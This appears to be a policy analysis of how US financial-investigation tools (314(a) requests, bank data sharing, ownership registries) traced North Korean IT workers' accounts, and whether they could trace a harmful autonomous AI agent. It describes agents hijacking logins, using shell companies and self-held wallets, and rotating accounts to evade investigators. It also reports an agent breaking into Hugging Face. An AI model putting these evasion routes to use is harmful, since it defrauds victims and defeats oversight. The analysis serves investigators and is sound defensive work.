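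Searching by name would have found some of these accounts. Many of the account holders had written "Silver Star" in their details, and one had given the sanctioned company's full name and an address in Jilin. From September 2018, the payment company could have found that account by checking its customers against the sanctions list. Investigators needed the server to find the accounts under unrelated names.

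In February and July 2022, judges approved search warrants for Google and Microsoft accounts connected to the group. Messages in those accounts contained more email addresses, bank accounts, phone numbers, fake company names and stolen identities. The FBI gave the email addresses and financial details to the payment company, which used them to find more accounts. In October 2022 the FBI applied to seize about $1.13 million, including $807,000 in 26 accounts that it had tied to Silverstar and the Russian company. A later Justice Department affidavit covers another $445,000 in nine accounts.

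The FBI filed its application 38 months after the interview. The group opened at least three of the 26 accounts after the interview, between November 2020 and April 2021. The five accounts with the largest balances had already sent about $8 million to bank accounts in China and had only about $504,000 left between them.

Part of the delay may have been deliberate. In August 2020 an undercover FBI employee agreed to host a laptop for the same stranger, which let the FBI watch what the workers did on it. In July 2021 it saw a worker log in to a payment account under a stolen identity and try to send $1,300 to one of the 26 accounts. The payment failed, but it linked the two accounts. Freezing the known accounts in 2019 would have saved more of the money, but it would also have alerted the workers that someone was looking for them.

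### What the accounts had in common

The FBI connected many of the remaining accounts through small details. Several account holders gave the same postal address in China, or nearly the same one. Some used email addresses made of "eden" and three other letters, and two accounts had the same answer to a security question. Google's cookies, small files that websites leave in a browser, showed that someone had opened two email accounts in the same browser on the same device. One payment account had an address in Texas, but its security answers were Korean names.

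A name search would have found none of these links, and no single company had the data to find them all. The payment company had the postal addresses and security answers, while Google had the cookies and the recovery addresses that connected one email account to another. US banks can share device data with each other, but the FBI needed warrants to get the contents of the email accounts.

The workers also moved money between accounts they controlled to hide where it came from, but every transfer left a record connecting two accounts. One payment account was used to pay for Silverstar's public website. Investigators could follow these payments without knowing anyone's name.

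The laptops could be traced through their delivery addresses. The indictment in the Wang case describes hundreds of packages that arrived at Kejia Wang's home addressed to other people. At least 20 packages, addressed to at least eight people, went to one helper's home in New York. Each employer had sent only its own laptop and saw nothing odd. Comparing the employers' delivery records would have made the repeated address obvious, but searching for any one of the names would have missed it.

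An employer can be the first to notice a false worker. The security firm CrowdStrike watches its customers' networks, and the FBI said cooperation with private companies was central to the Texas operation. An employer that catches a false worker can also give investigators the account number from its payroll, which is much more useful than the false name. The employer's other staff may be worth checking too. In a separate case that prosecutors announced in June 2025, a Serbian company hired "Peter Xiao" on the recommendation of another employee, and both men were North Koreans using false names.

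Freelance platforms can look for similar patterns. ClearanceJobs (2024) lists warning signs such as several accounts logging in from one internet address, new accounts reusing another account's identity documents, and clients who rate a worker highly and share that worker's payment account. A platform can check for all of these without knowing a suspect's name.

A name search can help if investigators search wage records instead of bank records. Employers reported many of the workers' wages to the tax and social security authorities under the victims' names. According to IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue for* (2024), Chapman's scheme created false tax debts for more than 35 people. Fortune (2025) reports that one victim couldn't get unemployment benefits because an IT worker was using their social security number. Investigators who look up a victim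 can see which companies reported wages and ask those companies for the account numbers. But they may not know whom to look up until a tax bill reaches the victim.

Searches by name work best for the helpers. Chapman received workers' wages in her own US accounts, so any bank that got a 314(a) request in her name could have found the accounts she held there. Learning a helper's name is harder, though one helper sometimes leads to another. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who rented out false identities, ran a laptop farm in Virginia. In autumn 2023 an unhappy customer told him to send a computer from that farm to Chapman. The shipment connected two groups that prosecutors charged in separate cases.

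Didenko's case also shows why a search limited to banks can miss many accounts. He managed as many as 871 identities and gave his customers access to accounts at money transmitters so they wouldn't have to open a US bank account in person, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme That Generated Income*. Most registered money transmitters don't receive 314(a) requests.

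### Putting a company in between

In 2021 the manager of a North Korean IT company told Kejia Wang to set up a US company and open accounts for it, according to the Wang indictment. Wang registered Hopana Tech LLC at his home address and later opened a business account in its name. Between January 2022 and April 2024, American companies paid about $465,000 into the account. About $376,000 of that, or 81 percent, then went to accounts connected to people overseas.

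Hopana Tech had no employees and did no business of its own, as the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* explains. But it had a website and an American address, so a payment to it looked like an ordinary payment to a software contractor. A bank search for a worker's name, real or stolen, would have missed its account. Even a 314(a) request about Wang could have missed it, because banks don't have to search the names of companies' owners.

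Wang doesn't seem to have hidden his connection to the company, so investigators might have been able to use a searchable list of company owners to trace him to Hopana Tech and his second company, Tony WKJ. The list probably wouldn't have led them to the manager in North Korea, because Wang would have had to put the manager's name on the form for it to appear there.

Criminals can repeat this trick many times. In an unrelated case, the Justice Department charged two people in New York with managing a network that opened 140 bank accounts in the names of about 45 shell companies. They allegedly used the accounts to launder at least $43 million from investment scams. If investigators discovered one company and asked every bank about it, they would find about three accounts on average and still have some 44 companies to identify.

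### The end of ownership reporting

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. FinCEN began collecting the reports in January 2024 but, after lawsuits and delays, exempted all US companies in March 2025.

FinCEN made the exemption permanent with a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they don't have to name American owners. A foreign company that only has an account at an American payment service doesn't have to report. In the Wang case, some wages went to accounts registered for such companies in China and the United Arab Emirates.

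According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), the remaining database held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, of which foreign companies had filed only about 15,000. Investigators with access could still search all of them. FinCEN had not decided what to do with the reports that the law no longer requires. If it keeps them, they will become less useful as companies change hands, because US companies don't have to update them.

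Few investigators were using the database anyway. FinCEN gave six federal agencies access in a pilot programme. Two of them, the Postal Inspection Service and the IRS's criminal investigators, left in mid-2025. The FBI's agreement expired in February 2026, and nobody renewed it. The FBI and the IRS investigators had worked together on the Chapman case.

Searches fell sharply in October 2024. FinCEN officials attributed the fall to lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption, but the first court order pausing the reporting deadlines came two months later, and the exemption five months later. The agencies may have been testing the system and found little in it, because most companies had until January 2025 to file.

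The government's main argument for the exemption is that it reduces the burden on businesses. GAO reports that the exemption cut the number of companies that had to file from about 32.5 million to 124,000. Nearly all of those millions of companies were presumably honest, and a criminal could leave a name off the form. Banks also still have to ask corporate customers who owns them.

Critics of the exemption can point out that Congress wanted the database because, as GAO warns, criminals use shell companies to hide their identities and launder money. GAO also says that most states don't require a company to say who owns it, either when it forms or later. Investigators could have used the database to find the names of a suspect's companies before they knew which banks to ask, then put those names in a 314(a) request.

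The database would not have exposed the Wangs in time. Their companies were several years old and had until 1 January 2025 to report, after the scheme had ended. It might have helped with later schemes that used American helpers, because they often register companies in their own names. It would have helped much less against anyone willing to lie on the form.

Congress or FinCEN could recover some of the benefit without asking companies to file anything. FinCEN could require banks answering a 314(a) request to search the owners' names they already collect. This would increase the banks' work, but it would affect only companies with bank accounts.

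In September, however, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that FinCEN was preparing a rule on how banks identify their customers and those customers' owners. FinCEN's November proposal would let banks ask companies about their owners less often. Banks' forms are now the main record of who owns most US companies, so any loss of accuracy in them will matter more than it would have two years ago.

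### What carries over to an AI agent

An AI agent could copy much of this operation. The North Korean workers never had to visit an employer or a bank branch, and one group could run dozens of identities from a single server. An agent that does paid work over the internet could also collect its wages through accounts in other people's names. Searching for those names would fail for the same reasons, but investigators could still find the agent through shared servers and payments between accounts.

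Some of the evidence against the North Koreans existed because they were human and worked for a government. They chatted in Korean about schedules and pay, reused words they could remember, and sent most of the money to banks in China. Sanctions also gave the FBI legal grounds to seize wages for work that would otherwise have been lawful. An agent acting on its own might have no colleagues to write to and no government to pay, and it could spend its money on computing instead of sending it to one country.

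An AI agent might still need human helpers. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI alert about the growing list of things North Koreans pay Americans to do, including appearing on camera, submitting fingerprints and taking urine tests. An agent applying for a job with those requirements would have to hire someone too. The FBI could then question that person, as it questioned the American with four laptops in 2019. But an agent that used only services it could join online might never need a helper who could become a witness.

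Arrests also have a limited effect when the people in charge are out of reach. Eight of the defendants in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026, and iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expected the disruption from the Texas operation to be short-lived. The North Koreans have to recruit and train a new helper whenever they lose one. An agent would have to replace its helpers too, but if an account needed no helper, the agent could replace it as soon as another company approved its application.

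## Could these channels map the accounts of a harmful AI agent?

AI agents already open bank accounts and spend money, but the bank's customer is still a person or a company. Investigators mostly use these channels to search for customers, so how much of an agent's money they can find depends on whose accounts it uses.

### How agents get access to money

In April 2026 Meow, a San Francisco financial technology company, began letting AI agents open accounts on a company's behalf. *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) explains that the agent can fill in the application, issue cards and prepare payments, but by default a human has to approve any movement of money. *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that a business can loosen these controls by setting higher limits and fewer approval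 steps.

Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026) describes a trial in which a writer for an investment fund asked an AI agent, in one prompt, to open a business bank account. The writer did nothing else until the agent reached the verification documents, which a human had to sign off. The business is the customer, and investigators can search for it by name.

An agent can also use an account that someone already has. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reports that major US banks have found agents working inside customers' accounts without the bank's permission. In most cases the customer had given the agent their login, which most banks forbid. Some agents phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users. One bank executive said it was hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether a customer had authorised an agent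 or it had "gone rogue". These reports come from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

Card companies are building payment systems for agents too. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, reports that Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines lets agents pay each other small amounts, for example to buy data from a website piece by piece. Stripe, Visa, PayPal and Google have similar projects.

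A self-held cryptocurrency wallet can be used without being any company's customer. Anchorage Digital's *Who Banks the Agents?* points out that companies supplying the software for these wallets never hold the money, so anti-money-laundering monitoring doesn't cover them. Anchorage is a crypto firm that would like to bank agents itself, but FATF raised a similar concern in March 2026, warning that transfers between self-held wallets can bypass regulated firms, according to the news site Invezz (2026).

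| How the agent gets access | Who is the customer | What a search by name needs |
|---|---|---|
| It applies for a business account | the company | the company's name |
| It uses someone's login | the person who opened the account | that person's name |
| It pays through a card scheme | normally the cardholder | the cardholder's name |
| It uses a crypto exchange | whoever the exchange identified | that customer's name |
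| It controls a self-held wallet | nobody | impossible |

### Whether an agent could open accounts without help

The best-known tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its RepliBench benchmark has 20 evaluations of skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial firm's identity checks and buying computing power. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

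The 60 percent figure is an average over different tasks, so it doesn't mean that the models passed 60 percent of identity checks. The tasks were also simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. However, models have improved a great deal since then. Even at the time, they were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves and keeping access to the computers that held the copies.

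An agent can also open many accounts even if most of its applications fail. If one in ten succeeds, 400 applications produce 40 accounts and 360 rejections. But banks that compare their rejected applications might notice a pattern.

Criminals already use AI to get past identity checks. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes suspects in one country who combined stolen documents with their own details, opened bank accounts under these hybrid identities and fooled facial recognition systems. It also describes AI agents that manage hundreds of mule accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through online gambling. FATF says several of its scenarios come from real cases, but doesn't say whether this is one of them. People direct the AI in all of these examples.

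In at least one serious incident, an agent attacked a victim that nobody had directed it to attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that its own models were responsible, according to BioCatch, which sells fraud detection software. OpenAI had given the models a series of security challenges in an internal test. The incident is evidence that an agent can cause harm outside its developer's systems, but BioCatch's account doesn't mention bank accounts, so it doesn't show that an agent can build a financial network.

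Agents are also getting more tools for handling money. AISI classified more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new ones increasingly let the AI transfer assets or trade rather than only read data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that the interfaces worked.

### What regulators have said about agents

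FATF's paper warns that criminals could use agents to run whole laundering operations with little human oversight, rerouting payments in real time to avoid scrutiny. It also says there is no consistent or enforceable global standard for AI. FATF's existing rules require financial firms to assess the risks of new technologies, which should include agents, but that doesn't give investigators a new way to search for one.

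21 Analytics, a compliance software company, summarises a later FATF report that describes AI as a "structural risk factor". According to the summary, agents may help attackers find flaws in cryptocurrency software, and the attackers can then quickly split the stolen assets among several services.

American regulators have mostly dealt with related problems, such as digital identification. In September 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators explained how banks can accept mobile driver's licences, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN, banking agencies release FAQs on digital credentials, customer ID* (2026). A bank must consider any signs of fraud when it decides whether it knows the customer's true identity. Digital licences may be harder to forge than a photo of a plastic card, but they don't stop the real owner from showing the licence and then letting an agent use the account.

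In April, three bank regulators left AI agents out of their revised guidance on model risk because the technology was still new and changing quickly, according to Middesk, which sells business identity checks. The guidance covers the models banks themselves use, so including agents would not have settled how banks should treat a customer's agent.

For now, the ordinary customer rules apply. Crowe's *Crypto Asset Wallet Due Diligence in the Era of AI* argues that banks should add to their existing checks instead of replacing them, because identifiable people or legal entities still open and hold the accounts. This approach works well when the customer knows what the agent is doing, but badly when the customer is a victim or has never heard of the agent.

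### Whom investigators can name

A 314(a) request must concern an individual, entity or organisation that investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. This creates two problems when they are looking for an AI agent.

The first is that software is not a person or a company in US law, so the request has to name someone else. The obvious choice is the agent's operator, the person or company that set it up and runs it. If the operator helped to hide the money, investigators can probably justify the request. But if the operator lost control of the agent and reported it to the police, investigators may have no grounds to suspect the operator of anything. They have even less reason to suspect someone whose account the agent hijacked.

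The second problem is that serious harm may not involve money laundering or terrorism. Suppose an agent earns money by writing software for honest clients and spends it on computers that it uses to attack a water company. The attack is a crime, but the money didn't come from one. Money laundering also generally requires a person who knows that the money comes from crime, and there may be no such person if the agent acted alone.

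Investigators will often be able to get around the second problem. An agent that opens accounts with stolen identities has probably left evidence of bank fraud, and one that extorts money has produced criminal proceeds. The hardest case is an agent that earns its money honestly and uses accounts that people willingly lent it.

The other channels are less restrictive. Investigators can search banks' existing reports without first proving money laundering, and they can subpoena a particular bank in an ordinary criminal investigation. But without a 314(a) request, they can't ask thousands of institutions at once.

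Congress could fix this by allowing requests in emergencies where an AI system is causing serious harm, whether or not anyone has laundered money. Investigators could then name the people and companies whose accounts the agent may be using, and tell banks that they are not suspects, since banks may otherwise close a victim's account. A judge could approve these requests to keep the exception from becoming a general power to search for anyone's accounts.

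### A hypothetical agent with 40 accounts

The following example is hypothetical. An agent breaks into companies' computers and demands money to leave. It uses 40 accounts:

- 6 in its operator's name, including one at a crypto exchange
- 10 in the names of five companies, two accounts each
- 10 in the names of other people, some of whom it deceived and some of whose accounts it hijacked
- 6 abroad
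- 8 self-held crypto wallets

On day 0 a victim pays the agent and immediately complains to the FBI. The payment goes to an account held by one of the companies, whose founding papers name the operator. Investigators suspect the operator of laundering the money, so they can make a 314(a) request.

The other assumptions are fairly generous to the investigators. Everyone they ask answers correctly, and no two accounts are at the same institution. To start with, we also assume that the agent keeps the same 40 accounts throughout.

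**Suspicious activity reports.** On day 1, investigators search for the operator and the company. They find reports covering 12 accounts, including the one the victim paid. Five are in the operator's name, five belong to three of the companies, and two belong to other people whom the banks had linked to the operator.

**Recall.** The FBI asks the first bank to freeze the money, but it has already left that bank. By day 3 the FBI has traced it through a deceived person's account to an account abroad, which adds two accounts to the map.

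**Public ledger.** Investigators subpoena the crypto exchange where the operator has an account. By day 12 they have its records and have traced withdrawals to five of the agent's eight wallets.

In a 314(a) request, investigators ask about the operator and the three companies they know. FinCEN posts the request on day 9, banks have until day 23 to reply, and ruling out accounts that belong to strangers takes another five days. On day 28 the investigators have ten accounts, but only two are new.

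**314(b) sharing.** The recall prompts the first bank to ask other banks about the devices and payments involved. The last reply arrives on day 24, and on day 38 the first bank files a report that lists nine accounts. The name searches had already found four of them. Of the five new ones, two belong to a fourth company and three are in other people's names.

On day 5, FinCEN sends an Egmont request to the FIU in the country that received the money. The FIU answers 30 business days later, on day 47, with two more accounts from its central register. FinCEN knows of no link to the countries where the other three foreign accounts are, so it doesn't ask them.

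| Day | Source | New accounts | Total found | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | victim's complaint | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 1 | suspicious activity reports | 11 | 12 | 30% |
| 3 | recall | 2 | 14 | 35% |
| 12 | exchange records and public ledger | 5 | 19 | 47.5% |
| 28 | 314(a) request | 2 | 21 | 52.5% |
| 38 | 314(b) sharing | 5 | 26 | 65% |
| 47 | Egmont request and foreign register | 2 | 28 | 70% |
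| 60 | nothing further | 0 | 28 | 70% |

By day 60, investigators have found all six accounts in the operator's name and eight of the ten company accounts. They have also found six of the ten accounts in other people's names, three of the six accounts abroad, and five of the eight wallets.

Finding 70 percent of the accounts took seven weeks, and an agent is unlikely to keep the same accounts for that long. Suppose that by day 60 it has replaced half of its 40 accounts, dropping those that investigators have found at the same rate as those they haven't. It still uses 14 of the 28 they found, and they know nothing about the 20 new ones, so they know only 35 percent of its current accounts. The share would be lower if the agent notices when a bank freezes an account and abandons the ones connected to it.

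The investigators learn the fourth company's name on day 38. If they make a new 314(a) request about it that day, and it takes as long as the first, the answer will arrive on day 65.

The result also depends heavily on whether investigators have the operator's name. Suppose the victim's payment had gone to a deceived person's account instead, and nothing in the bank's file pointed to the operator. The search of existing reports would find only that account, and investigators would have nobody to name in a 314(a) request. Without the operator's exchange account, they would have no starting point for finding the wallets. If the recall, the banks' sharing and the Egmont request still found as many new accounts as before, the total would be 10 out of 40, or 25 percent.

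### Estimating how many accounts are missing

Real investigators wouldn't know that there are 40 accounts. They might estimate the total by comparing two searches, as described earlier. If one search finds n₁ accounts, another finds n₂, and m accounts are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

In the example, the suspicious activity reports covered 12 accounts and the 314(a) request found 10, with 8 on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 accounts. The two lists together contain 14 different accounts, so investigators would conclude that only one is missing, when in fact 26 are.

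The estimate is so low because both searches depend on names that investigators can connect to the operator. The operator and the three known companies hold 12 US accounts. Each search found 10 of those, and 8 were on both lists, so the formula gives 10 × 10 / 8 = 12.5, close to the actual 12. But the 314(a) request couldn't find any of the other 28 accounts, which were abroad, in other names or in no name at all, so investigators can't estimate how many of those there are from its overlap with the first list.

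Investigators in this example could see that the estimate was wrong because by day 28 they had found 21 accounts, six more than the estimated total. If they had used only the two name searches, they might have believed the estimate and closed the case.

Two searches that work in different ways can give a better estimate. The banks' shared report on day 38, which relied on devices and payments, listed nine accounts, including four of the 14 from the name searches. This gives an estimate of 14 × 9 / 4 = 31.5, much closer to 40. The estimate is still rough because it depends on only four shared accounts. If the report had listed the same five new accounts but only three shared ones, the estimate would be about 37, and with five shared ones it would be 28.

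This estimate also leaves out accounts that neither method can reach, such as wallets that have never exchanged money with a known account. It can be too high if one method tends to find the accounts that the other misses, because the overlap will then be small even when few accounts are left. The estimate helps investigators decide whether to keep looking, but a low estimate doesn't prove that they have found nearly every account.

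### Agents still need people for some accounts

One reason to expect better results is that an agent usually needs a human to get a bank account, and that person, like the North Koreans' helpers, may become a witness.

This helps a great deal if one person is behind most of the accounts. If an agent's operator opens every account, the agent is not much harder to trace than an ordinary fraudster, and investigators can question or arrest the operator. It helps less if 20 people who don't know each other have each provided one account, because investigators have to find each of the 20 witnesses separately. A person whose account the agent has hijacked may know only that money is missing.

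Having to recruit people to open accounts can also slow an agent down. If persuading each person takes two days, an agent working on one person at a time can replace at most 15 accounts a month. But an agent can talk to many people at once, so this limit may not hold for long. Banks could do more to limit the agent by checking that the person who opened an account is still the one using it, at least before large payments or after a change of device.

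The need for a human is also partly a policy choice. Meow's customers can reduce the number of payment approvals, and its rivals may remove more steps. Regulators could require a human to pass the identity check for every new account, however much of the paperwork an agent does. This would be a small burden on honest businesses, which rarely open accounts, but it wouldn't affect self-held wallets.

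### Digital traces

An agent might leave better digital traces than a person because it works through computers, and several of its copies may use the same servers, software and instructions. The Dallas Fed reported in September 2026 that banks already use 314(b) to share signs of deepfakes and of automated attacks that take over many accounts at once.

Such traces can be very useful. In the North Korean case, one server led to 64 accounts. But those workers reused servers and email patterns partly because it would have been a nuisance to keep separate ones for each identity, which an agent may find much easier. FATF warns that criminals could train AI on ordinary customers' payments to produce transactions that look normal.

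Honest agents also make the traces harder to interpret, because many of them will run on servers from the same few cloud companies. Suppose a bank finds 5,000 accounts that agents have used from one group of servers, and only 18 of them, or 0.36 percent, belong to the harmful agent. Investigators would need to combine the server with another clue, such as payments between the accounts or the same unusual wording in several applications.

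This problem will get worse as more people use agents. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could handle as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending in 2030. Banks can now treat automated activity in a personal account as a warning sign, but they won't be able to if half their customers have an agent paying the bills. The bank executives in Mills's report already struggle to tell agents apart. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders say that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't designed for software acting as the customer.

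### Records from AI companies

The company that provides the AI model may help investigators more than any bank. If the agent runs on a commercial service, the provider may have the operator's name, payment card and IP addresses. In the 40-account example, investigators found 28 accounts when they knew the operator's name and 10 when they didn't, so getting the name from the provider could help them find 18 more.

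The provider may also have logs of what the agent did. If the agent filled in account applications or sent payment instructions through the model, the logs could show accounts that no bank has connected to each other. Investigators might get most of the list from these logs in a day or two, including wallets and foreign accounts that a 314(a) request can't reach.

However, the logs may be incomplete. Meow, for example, keeps account numbers from the AI and sends users to a secure link for sensitive steps. The logs would still show that the agent used Meow, so investigators could ask Meow for the account. An agent might also use several providers, or a provider might have deleted its logs before anyone asked for them. Since the logs may contain private conversations, investigators will usually need legal process to get them.

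OpenAI could say that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face incident because it had been running them itself. But if someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are freely available, and runs it on their own computers, no AI company has a record of what it does. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a capable agent doesn't have to depend on a commercial provider. The agent still has to run somewhere, and if the computers are rented, the rental company may have a customer name and payment details, though the name could be false, like those on the bank accounts.

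AI companies could prepare for such cases by agreeing with FinCEN now on whom to contact, what to preserve and how to send account numbers securely. A company that detects one of its models using accounts without permission could then tell investigators the same day, instead of waiting for a victim to complain.

### Giving agents an identifier

Several researchers have proposed giving each agent its own identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that this would help after an incident, because someone could restrict the agent causing harm without shutting down others. The permission codes that apps use today can't do this well, because they don't connect an agent's activity across companies or link an agent to the smaller agents it creates.

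*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) describes what the identifier could contain. The agent would have a unique code and a cryptographic key to prove the code is its own. The record attached to the code would name the agent's creator, owner and controller, and include a digital fingerprint of its model and software. An investigator who found the code in one bank's records could learn whom to question and what to search for at other banks.

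The code would have to mean the same thing everywhere. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes between local identifiers, which work only within one company's systems, and global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. If each bank gave the agent a different local number, investigators would need a way to link them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between identifiers that belong to one agent and partial ones that several agents can share. For instance, the name of the underlying model might fit thousands of agents.

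The payments industry is working on its own version. In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced plans to develop a way to recognise trusted agents across their networks, through a platform set up by Singapore's central bank. Zhuoqun Bian, president of the related company Ant Digital Technologies, said financial firms need to know who an agent is, whom it belongs to and who authorised it. Investigators could answer many of their questions with a system that recorded all three, though the companies mainly want one so that agents can shop in more places.

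There are serious objections to giving agents identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that thieves could steal identifiers, and that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. A global identifier could also let companies track someone's agent across shops and learn what that person buys. Giving the agent a different code for each company, and letting only an authorised body link the codes, would reduce this risk, but investigators would then depend on that body to answer quickly.

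Adoption is a bigger difficulty. A service that deals only with agents can refuse any that have no identifier. A bank that also serves humans can't do this as easily, because an agent can log in as the customer and present no identifier. Extending the system to all software would stop agents from claiming to be ordinary programs, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* says this could be infeasible.

Identifiers would therefore help most with agents that start out legitimate. If a company's purchasing agent began to misuse its accounts, its code might lead investigators to all of them within hours. An agent built to commit fraud would probably avoid services that require a code, or use a stolen one. In the 40-account example, a code might quickly reveal the accounts the agent opened through services made for agents, but not the hijacked accounts or the self-held wallets.

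Identifiers would help even that much only if banks kept them with account records and could search for them. FinCEN could allow a 314(a) request to include an agent's identifier alongside the operator's name, as requests now include a social security number. The operator would still be the legal subject, but a bank could also report an account in a stranger's name if the agent had used it.
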